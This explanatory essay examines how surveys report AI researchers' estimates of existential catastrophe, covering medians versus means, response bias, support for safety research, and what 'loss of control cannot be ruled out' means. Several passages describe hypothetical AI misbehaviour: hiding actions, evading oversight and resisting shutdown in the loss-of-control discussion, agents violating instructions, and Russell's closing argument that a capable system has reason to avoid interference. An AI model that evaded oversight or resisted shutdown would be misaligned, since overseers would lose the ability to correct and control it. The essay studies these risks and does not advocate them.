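# Communicating Expert Agreement on AI Risk When Probability Estimates Differ

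## How experts differ on the probability of an AI catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Some put the chance at or very near zero, a few put it near 100%, and many put it between 1% and 25%. One series of surveys has collected such estimates since 2016, mainly from people who publish at the large AI conferences, and by 2026 the figures appeared regularly in newspaper headlines.

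Two short, accurate summaries of the same survey can leave quite different impressions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran a survey of researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. A writer could report either that half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction, or of something comparably bad, at 10% or more, or that 72% want more research on AI safety, meaning research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives both results.

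The first message is based on a *probability figure*, which is either one person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or a summary of many people's estimates. The second is based on a *shared claim*, a statement that most of a defined group of experts accept even though their probability estimates differ. For example, the 72% can include both a researcher who answered 1% and one who answered 50%.

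An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Surveys often ask about both outcomes in one question. Someone who sees a 50% chance that AI systems will permanently take control of the world, but expects people to survive, could truthfully answer 50% to the combined question and close to 0% to a question about extinction alone.

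*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to extinction or something comparably bad. There is no convention for what counts as doom, when it has to happen by, or whether the estimate assumes that governments do nothing about it. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before this could happen: planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Loss of control and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. People might lose control of some systems for a month and then recover it, and a terrorist group might cause a catastrophe by using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

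### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The best-known numbers come from the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 answered. One question asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people given this wording. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the full range as 0% to 100%.

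People call both the median and the mean an "average", but here one is three times the other. To see how this can happen, suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median, which is the middle of the ordered list, is 5%. The mean, which is the total divided by ten, is 16.4%, and the two highest answers make up almost three quarters of that total. If the most worried researcher changed 70% to 20%, the mean would fall to 11.4% and the median would stay at 5%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, whereas a few very worried people can pull the mean up. Very unconcerned people cannot pull it down to match, because nobody can answer less than 0%.

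A third summary is the *share above a threshold*, the percentage of respondents whose estimate is at or above a given value. In the invented list, four people in ten answered 10% or more, so the share above that threshold is 40%. Grace and colleagues report that the share above the 10% threshold in the real survey was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording.

AI Impacts used three versions of the question and assigned them at random. About half of the respondents got the general wording, about a quarter got the same question with a limit of a hundred years, and the rest were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future AI systems. The median was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the loss-of-control version. (The 51% must come from the loss-of-control version, because a median of 5% means that at most half of the answers were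 above 5%.) Taken literally, these results are inconsistent, because catastrophe through loss of control cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe by all routes combined. This looks like a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture.

AI Impacts has kept all the versions in later surveys because of this sensitivity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, lead researcher Katja Grace describes the numbers as rough estimates that are a better reason for urgent, more dedicated analysis than for acting on the exact values. Grace and colleagues add that the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skills.

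Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply, which is possible given the 15% response rate. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he had declined to take part because of how the questions were framed. AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and only about a tenth of respondents had taken a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median, 5%, as everybody else. This makes it hard to attribute the median to a motivated minority, but it also suggests that the median reflects respondents' expertise less than the phrase "AI researchers estimate"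 implies.

### The 2024 survey

For the next survey, AI Impacts sent almost the same questions to 19,874 addresses. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Of the 1,489 answers to the three versions combined, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

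The headline "Researchers' estimate of an AI catastrophe doubles" would be true of the median but misleading about the mean, which rose by about two points. The ten invented answers can produce the same effect. If the two people who said 5% both said 10% instead, the median would double and the share answering at least 10% would rise from 40% to 60%, but the mean would rise only from 16.4% to 17.4%. People answering this sort of question seem to like round numbers, so a modest shift in the middle of the group can move the median from one round number to the next.

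The researchers at AI Impacts think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, whose views many readers would most like to know, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supplied the addresses. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when the results came out. Most of the advances, and all of the accidents with AI agents, that dominated the news in the summer of 2026 happened between the survey and its publication. Nobody can tell from these data whether the same people would now give higher figures.

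Surveys can give a very different picture when they ask AI researchers about their main concern instead of the probability of catastrophe. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Portfolio reports that only 3% of those who answered an open question named existential risk as their main concern. Writing for the team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the survey suggests they are not. AI Impacts points out that the response rate was only 4%. Whatever the quality of the samples, this result is compatible with the probability estimates, because a person can assign a 10% chance to extinction at some unspecified date and still worry more, day to day, about fake videos and unfair hiring software.

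### Forecasters, safety specialists and people who will not give a number

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival, with specialists in each threat and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. The median specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. By one calculation from the published answers, the middle 90% of estimates from the two groups combined ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

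The superforecasters have the better record, but it comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one has a record on events that can happen only once. The specialists know more about AI, but some of them presumably chose the field because they already thought the danger was great. A report that gives only one group's figure hides the choice between them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for instance, says that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, and leaves out the superforecasters.

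Selection has a much larger effect at the other end of the scale. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees who lead or shape work on AI safety and similar threats estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ran from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The organisers invited the attendees because they work on existential risk, and few people make a career of a danger they consider negligible, so the median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. The spread within the group is more informative. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, a more than threefold difference among people who share a profession and much of their reading and outlook.

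Respondents' written comments suggest that part of the gap comes from defining terms differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences, after proper reflection, kept a major influence on events. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different percentages.

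In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published the answers of 50 Nordic researchers and experts to a question about the risk of advanced AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. A summary by the Swedish news service Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, describes three camps. The highest figures, 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that far too little is known to make any estimate.

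Surveys can easily miss the third group, who think nobody knows the probability. A median can only include people who give a number, and in the AI Impacts survey, whose organisers paid respondents for their time, an average of 96% of the people who saw each question answered it. That may mean that AI researchers are comfortable giving such estimates, or that people tend to fill in a percentage box when a form has one. Members of the third group who skip the question are missing from the median, and those who enter a number such as 5% are misrepresented in it.

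Surveys can ask for verbal ratings instead of numerical probabilities. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% chose "very plausible", 33% "somewhat plausible" and 8% "not at all plausible". The percentages deserve little trust because the online sample was so small. Verbal ratings let people who would refuse to write "15%" register an opinion, but "somewhat plausible" may mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another.

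### The same percentage for different events

These figures differ partly because experts disagree about the future and partly because the questions covered different events and time periods.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
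| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Specialists; superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | Medians 3%; about 0.4% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| *Svenska Dagbladet*, 2026 | 50 Nordic experts | Extinction or comparable loss of control | 2050 | Low to 80%; some gave no figure |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 AI experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

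The last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see their colleagues' reasoning between rounds. Its threshold for "catastrophic" is far below extinction, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify. "Experts see a more than 10% chance of AI catastrophe" fairly summarizes both this study and half of the answers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, but the events they describe differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

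Individuals' figures vary in the same way, usually with less explanation. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% in an interview and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Williams's figure applies only if nobody intervenes, so his overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks intervention is likely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

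Details like these are quickly lost when a figure is repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the same company, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no probability. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes both men correctly, but its opening summary says Anthropic's "AI safety researchers" estimate a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". The summary thus attributes Hubinger's estimate to a group and shortens his time limit by about six years.

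Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that the AI field "can't agree on anything". He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which a quarter of the estimates were 1% or lower, the median was 10%, and the top quarter ranged from 25% to 100%.

Experts who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can still agree that it is at least some minimum. If the lower quartile of survey answers is 1%, then about three quarters of respondents put the probability at 1% or more, whether their own estimate was 2% or 60%. The remaining quarter or so gave lower answers, and many of them may regard the whole subject as a distraction, so an accurate message can't claim that all experts agree. The size of the majority depends on the threshold the writer chooses. A threshold of 10% makes a much stronger claim than 1%, but only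 51% of the 1,489 answers support it, and a couple of dozen different answers would have eliminated that majority.

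## Do researchers agree that safety research deserves more priority?

AI Impacts has asked in several of its surveys whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and in the two latest, about seven in ten respondents said yes. Statements about what society should do don't require the writer to choose a probability threshold, and the call for more safety research has the best survey evidence among them.

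### The question and the answers

AI Impacts defined AI safety research for respondents as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable. Its examples were making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), and policy research on maximizing the public benefits of AI. It then asked how much society should "prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it is currently prioritized".

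To keep the 2023 survey short, the team put most questions to a random subset of respondents, and 1,329 of the 2,778 answered the one about how much priority safety research should get. Grace and colleagues report that 70% chose "more" or "much more", slightly above the 2022 result. In the December 2024 survey, the figure was 72%, according to Portfolio. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68% favored giving AI safety more priority. The questions behind all three percentages defined safety broadly.

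The 2024 totals are some evidence that people whose probability estimates differ share this agreement. If 72% want more safety research and 51% put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more, then at least 21% of the sample want more research and gave a probability below 10%. The share is exactly 21% only if everyone who gave 10% or more wants more research. Someone can reasonably hold both views, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify a fairly cheap precaution.

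The totals are much less informative about the most skeptical respondents. About a quarter of the probability estimates were 1% or lower, and 28% of respondents did not ask for more safety research. These could in principle be nearly the same people, in which case the agreement would not extend to the researchers a writer would most like to include. Ruling that out would require a cross-tabulation showing how respondents who gave different probability estimates answered the research question.

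### How much the low response rate matters

With 1,329 answers, chance alone would move the 70% by only two or three points. The larger worry is that 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, which could bias the results. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the 40% of respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If such worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be only about 20%.

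The same assumption, that supporters were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, would cut support for more safety research from 70% to 44%. Of every 100 respondents, 70 want more and 30 don't. Dividing the 70 by three to correct for their higher reply rate leaves about 23, and 23 out of 53 is 44%. Supporters would remain a majority as long as they were less than 2.3 times as likely to reply. By comparison, the narrow 2024 majority at the 10% threshold would disappear if the people in it were 4% more likely to reply than the rest.

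A ratio of 2.3 seems too high, given how little the invitation revealed. In its account of the method, AI Impacts names two groups that could distort the results:

- **Safety specialists** are probably more likely to take part. The tenth of respondents with a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines give a rough ceiling on the specialists' share. Take all of these people out, assume that every one of them wanted more safety research, and the 70% falls to 67%.
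- **Researchers who dislike the survey** sometimes refuse to answer it. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be a tenth of the people who didn't reply, though Grace doubts that there are so many. If all of them opposed more safety research, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the figure would be 64%.

A poll that small can't set a firm limit on the size of the second group. But there would still be a majority even if the bias were considerably worse than either calculation assumes.

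### Safety research as a broad category

The people who want more safety research may want quite different kinds of it. For example, fairness research, which has many supporters who care little about extinction, could be inflating the total support. AI Impacts tested this part of the problem by adding methods to "identify, measure, and mitigate biases in AI models" to the list of examples that some respondents saw. Their average answer differed from that of the other respondents by 3% of a standard deviation, far too little to distinguish from chance.

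This result is less reassuring than it looks, because respondents could count fairness research under either version. The shorter list already included policy research, and "potential risks" covers biased software. A more informative experiment would limit the definition to research on existential risk for a random half of the sample and measure how much of the 70% remained.

The respondents' other answers suggest that fewer of them would support more safety research if the definition covered only runaway AI. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.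 Someone who worries about deepfakes but not about runaway AI could sincerely ask for more safety research under AI Impacts' definition.

On the other hand, the second example on the list was research on long-term existential risks, so respondents who chose "more" were supporting a category that explicitly included it. A writer can fairly say that most researchers want more work on AI's risks, and that existential risk was among the examples. It would be wrong to say that 70% want more research on existential risk.

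### More than what?

AI Impacts didn't tell respondents how much safety research was already going on, so they had to rely on their own impression of the level in October 2023 or December 2024. A researcher who wanted more in 2023 could be content with the level in late 2026 without having changed her mind. Saying in the present tense that "researchers want more safety research" therefore goes slightly beyond the evidence.

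The mix of safety research has also changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 were about interpreting and understanding models, but only 32.5% were by 2025. The combined share of threat modeling, capability control, robustness and defense grew from 18% to 60%, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining language models. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of the field, shrank from 17.6% to 0.6%. The early percentages may be rough, since shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers. The total number of papers also changed, so the number of interpretability papers could well have grown even as their share fell. Even so, respondents who mainly had interpretability in mind when they asked for more safety research would find that it now makes up a smaller part of the field.

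Researchers' support for giving safety research more priority has barely changed, even though the field has. Perhaps their idea of a sufficient effort rose along with the effort. I think it is more likely that most respondents, who don't work on safety, had only a vague idea of the current level and were expressing a general attitude that this work matters and gets too little attention. That attitude is worth reporting, but a government can't use it to decide whether to raise its safety budget by 5% or triple it.

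AI Impacts also asked the question without naming anything that would get less priority if safety research got more. People readily approve of more of a good thing when nobody mentions what it would displace, and AI researchers may be especially willing to approve of more AI research.

### Important and hard, but no more valuable than other problems

AI Impacts came closer to asking for a ranking in a second set of questions. It summarized an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell argues that an advanced system pursuing a stated objective will deliver, in the summary's words, "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Getting a system to pursue what people want is the *alignment problem*. AI Impacts asked whether the argument pointed to an important problem. It also asked how valuable it was to work on that problem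 today, and how hard the problem was, compared with other problems in AI.

Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%), and 57% thought it was harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

Researchers can consistently call a problem important and deny that it deserves special effort now. They might expect progress to be too slow to justify the work, or think the systems that would make the problem urgent don't exist yet, so they would be guessing at how those systems will be designed. Respondents in 2023 could reasonably have held either view, though the second reason weakens as AI systems become more capable. This combination of answers therefore doesn't show that researchers dismiss the problem,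 but a writer can't use the 54% as evidence that the field wants to move people onto alignment.

The answer about value is also consistent with the 70%, because the two questions make different comparisons. "More than now" compares safety research with its present level, while "more valuable than other problems" compares it with everything else in the field. A hospital's doctors might agree that it should spend more on physiotherapy without any of them thinking that physiotherapy is more valuable than surgery. A shared claim based on the first comparison shouldn't imply the second.

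The 54% may also be inflated, because respondents had just read a short case for taking the problem seriously, and some were probably seeing the argument for the first time. Even after reading it, 46% chose a lower rating.

### Skeptics who still think colleagues should be concerned

The AI Impacts totals don't show whether the most skeptical researchers share the majority's view, but a smaller survey gives some evidence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI professionals and graduate students to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Seventy-seven percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated".

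The two percentages add up to 120, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. That is nearly half of those who called the risks overstated.

These people's views can be consistent. People who call a risk overstated are comparing their own estimate with what others say. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and keeps reading about people who put it at 50%, will say that the risk is overstated and may still think that 2% is far too high to ignore. The other statement is about professional responsibility. Structural engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing, and they would still be right to object if a newspaper said half of all bridges were about to fall.

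The averages for each profession show the same pattern. Industry respondents averaged 3.71 on whether technical researchers should be concerned and 3.57 on whether the risks are overstated, so they leaned toward agreeing with both. Safety researchers averaged 4.71 and 1.57. The two groups disagree sharply about whether the risks are overstated, but both lean toward thinking that technical researchers should be concerned.

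Another overlap is harder to explain. Forty-two percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both this statement and the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an engineered pathogen. Some may have agreed with the second statement simply because it sounded responsible. It is hard to disagree that professionals should be concerned about catastrophes, so agreement is weaker evidence of what respondents believe.

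The item in Field's survey closest to a question about priority was more informative. Only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Skeptics could easily have registered their objection by agreeing, but most did not. Industry respondents rejected the statement slightly more firmly than the safety researchers did.

Field's sample is a weak basis for exact figures. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and about 10% replied. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from a fellowship program in Cambridge. The fellowship researchers make up most of the safety specialists in the results. The total of 111 respondents also needs care, because Field gives the share of academics as 66.3%, which no whole number of people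 out of 111 can produce. All four of his occupational shares fit a total of 86, which would mean 8 safety researchers and 14 people from industry. With so few people, one or two changed answers could noticeably shift the averages for each profession, and the 77% is accurate to within about nine points at best.

A third of Field's respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Field concludes that communication should start by explaining these concepts. But the lack of concern may instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject.

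### Agreement about research, disagreement about speed

AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI development separately from safety research, though many readers will assume that researchers who want more safety work also want a slowdown. It asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future," assuming that any change would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the worry that a slowdown would only help a rival.

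| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 34.7% | 34% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 34% |

Neither survey found a majority for any one pace of progress. Portfolio reports that the share who preferred "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, but the total share who preferred slower progress hardly changed.

In the 2024 sample, 72% want more safety research but only 34% prefer slower progress, so at least 38% want the research without preferring a slowdown. That is more than half of those who want more safety research. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A reader could easily take "unsafe" as a call to slow down, but about two thirds of the respondents did not say they preferred slower progress.

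News reports on the Cybernews poll of October 2026 appeared to conflict. Playtech reported in a headline that almost 40% of the researchers wanted to slow the development of advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favored slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. Both can be accurate, because the majority apparently combines the researchers who would slow this work with those who would stop it.

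Combining neighboring answers is normal, and AI Impacts does it when it adds "more" to "much more", but the combined figure needs a label that fits everyone in it. If a majority is made up of some respondents who want to stop frontier AI and a larger group who only want to slow it, it is accurate to say that most respondents want to slow or stop it, but not that most researchers want to stop it.

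It is harder to tell whether those people resemble AI researchers in general. Cybernews ran the poll online from October 1 to 9 and counted anyone who had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including unreviewed preprints. Even if the 103 answers came from a random sample, a result just over 50% could easily mean 43% or 60% in the wider group. A moderate bias in who answered could also create the majority. If a third of all researchers favored slowing or stopping, and they were about twice as likely to answer as everyone else, about half of the answers would favor it. That bias is plausible for a poll about whether AI is dangerous, run in a month full of news about AI accidents.

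The wording also differs from the AI Impacts question in an important way. Someone can want the few companies building the most capable systems to slow down and still feel most optimistic about rapid progress in AI generally, such as in medical imaging or weather forecasting. Cybernews's respondents weren't especially pessimistic about AI as a whole, since 48.5% expected its long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good and 29.1% expected it to be bad.

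Opinion may have shifted between December 2024 and October 2026, given how much happened in those 22 months. But the Cybernews poll can't show whether it did, because it differed from the earlier survey in sample and wording as well as date. For now, the best evidence on researchers' views about the pace of AI development is nearly two years old and shows a three-way split. Claiming that researchers agree on a slowdown would require a better survey.

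### How the claim grows when people repeat it

The 2023 survey made news mainly for its 5% median. According to Scientific American, the headlines in early January 2024 all focused on that result. The claim about safety research had far more support among the respondents, but when it did reach the press, writers tended to make it stronger or vaguer.

Pillay (2024), an editorial fellow at TIME, told readers in September that although researchers' views vary widely, "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". But about 400 of the 1,329 people who answered the question in Grace and colleagues' survey had not chosen "more" or "much more". Changing 70% to everyone is a serious error, and an opponent can easily refute the claim by naming one prominent skeptic. Grace and colleagues had written of "broad agreement", which the data support.

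TIME's version also omitted the comparison with the present. A researcher who thinks safety research is already a priority and gets about the right amount of attention could agree that it needs to be prioritized, but would be among the 30% in the survey. "Prioritize" is therefore a weaker claim than "prioritize more", and AI Impacts didn't measure agreement with it.

America's New Majority Project's *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns* gives the correct percentage but changes the claim. It says that 70% of researchers "think minimizing AI risks should be prioritized", omitting both "more" and "research". Governments can minimize risks by funding research, but also by licensing developers, limiting computing power or banning some systems. The respondents endorsed only the research, and their answers about the pace of AI progress suggest that many would object to the other measures.

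An accurate sentence keeps the percentage, the group, the comparison and the word "research". The strongest version that the surveys support is something like this:

In surveys in 2023 and 2024, about 70% of the AI researchers who responded said society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

A writer with more room can add that the respondents had published at leading AI venues, that between 10% and 15% of those contacted replied, and that the risks ranged from bias to human extinction. The 2024 totals also support adding "including many who put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 10%", so that readers who distrust the high probability estimates still have a reason to take the agreement seriously. "Most AI researchers surveyed want more safety research" is short enough for a headline and still true.

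## Does "loss of control cannot be ruled out" say enough?

Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 0.1% can accept that "loss of control cannot be ruled out" as easily as someone who puts it at 50%. The claim can therefore get wide agreement, but readers can't learn from it how worried to be or what would help. Learning that 70% of researchers want more safety research would at least show them roughly what those researchers would like society to do.

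### Where the claim comes from

The most authoritative source for the claim that loss of control cannot be ruled out is probably the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the 2025 edition of a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI chaired by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Its wording is much narrower than the popular version. The report concludes that if AI progress is extremely rapid, it is "impossible to rule out" that systems capable of escaping human control will exist within several years, and that if progress is slower, such systems are unlikely to appear in that time.

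The conclusion also covers only what AI systems will be able to do. A system that could undermine human control might never do so, and the writers warned that predictions about capabilities "are not, by themselves, enough to justify loss of control concerns". The short version, "loss of control cannot be ruled out", omits the condition about speed, the time limit, and the difference between being able to escape control and escaping it.

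Both full editions state plainly that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. In the 2025 edition, some experts "consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two groups instead of three. One finds loss of control implausible, and the other thinks such scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention", given how severe they could be.

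The newer wording puts people who expect loss of control in the same group as people who think it improbable but serious, so a reader of the 2026 edition alone wouldn't learn that some experts think it likely. I wouldn't treat the change as evidence that opinion moved, because neither edition gives the size of any group, and the 2025 summary covered the next several years while the 2026 sentence gives no time frame. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of both, already described the likelihood of extreme control failures as "highly contentious".

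Until recently, what experts agreed on most firmly about loss of control was that existing systems were not capable enough to create any meaningful risk of it. The 2025 edition reported this agreement alongside a lack of consensus about the future, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats both. The 2026 edition gives the same judgment about current systems, but its evidence stops before December 2025.

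Other statements sound similar but are about different events. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An AI agent, a system that plans and acts toward a goal with little supervision, can violate an instruction without causing a catastrophe, for example by deleting the wrong files. GDN Online reported that Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, said at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His statement therefore also covers catastrophes in which an AI system obeys a malicious user, such as a terrorist.

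AI companies have made similar statements, mostly about weapons. According to the 2026 edition, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. When Anthropic announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

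These statements concern misuse by people, so a writer can't cite them as admissions about loss of control. But they show how "cannot be ruled out" can be informative. Anthropic had defined the danger in advance, tested for it, and committed to particular safeguards if the tests couldn't exclude it. Saying "we cannot rule it out" therefore meant the company had to adopt those safeguards, a burden it was willing to accept.

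### What the sentence can mean

Someone who says that loss of control cannot be ruled out may mean any of these:

1. It is possible in principle. Nothing in logic or physics prevents an AI system from permanently escaping human control.
2. Current evidence does not exclude it. People have studied how AI systems behave and how well safeguards work, and have found no good reason to set the possibility aside.
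3. It is likely enough to act on. The probability is above the *decision threshold*, the probability above which a given precaution is worth its cost.

Astronomers have found and tracked practically all the nearby asteroids ten kilometers wide, so although one could in principle hit the Earth next year, the evidence effectively excludes it and no one needs to prepare. Nobody has done anything comparable for AI. According to the 2026 edition, computer scientists, unlike engineers in mature safety-critical industries, cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviors. This is a substantive finding about the state of research, and further research could overturn it.

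Whether loss of control is likely enough to act on depends on the drawbacks of the precaution and how much good it does, so it isn't purely a scientific question. Two experts who both put the chance at 0.5% can disagree about whether to act. One expert can also reasonably say that 0.5% is enough to justify more research but far too little to justify halting AI development.

An expert can accept that loss of control cannot be ruled out and still reject a call to act. She may think the probability is too low to justify the proposed precaution, that dangerous systems are decades away and nothing useful can be done yet, or that the precaution wouldn't work. Anyone who moves from "experts agree it cannot be ruled out" to "experts agree we must act" attributes to her a conclusion she rejects.

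Experts don't all agree even on the claim about evidence. The 2026 edition mentions two arguments from experts who find loss of control implausible: that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Anyone confident of either would say there are good reasons to set the possibility aside. Surveys of AI researchers offer only indirect evidence of how many people take this view. About three quarters of the estimates in the 2024 AI Impacts survey were 1% or more, and a person who answers 1% presumably doesn't think the evidence excludes the outcome. But most respondents were answering a question about AI catastrophes of every kind, including misuse.

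Yes-or-no questions make the ambiguity worse. Three of the five experts in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) answered no. A reader can't tell from "no" alone whether they think the evidence rules out the danger or only that the danger is too unlikely to worry about.

### "It could happen"

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, wrote in his newsletter in 2023 that the arguments that AI could cause human extinction were frustratingly vague and came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove AI won't drive humanity extinct, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't attract aliens who wipe us out.

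This is a good objection to the claim that loss of control is possible in principle. It is weaker against the claim about evidence, because people who worry about AI can cite a mechanism and experiments. Most goals are harder to achieve if an overseer might interfere, so a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid interference. Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead."

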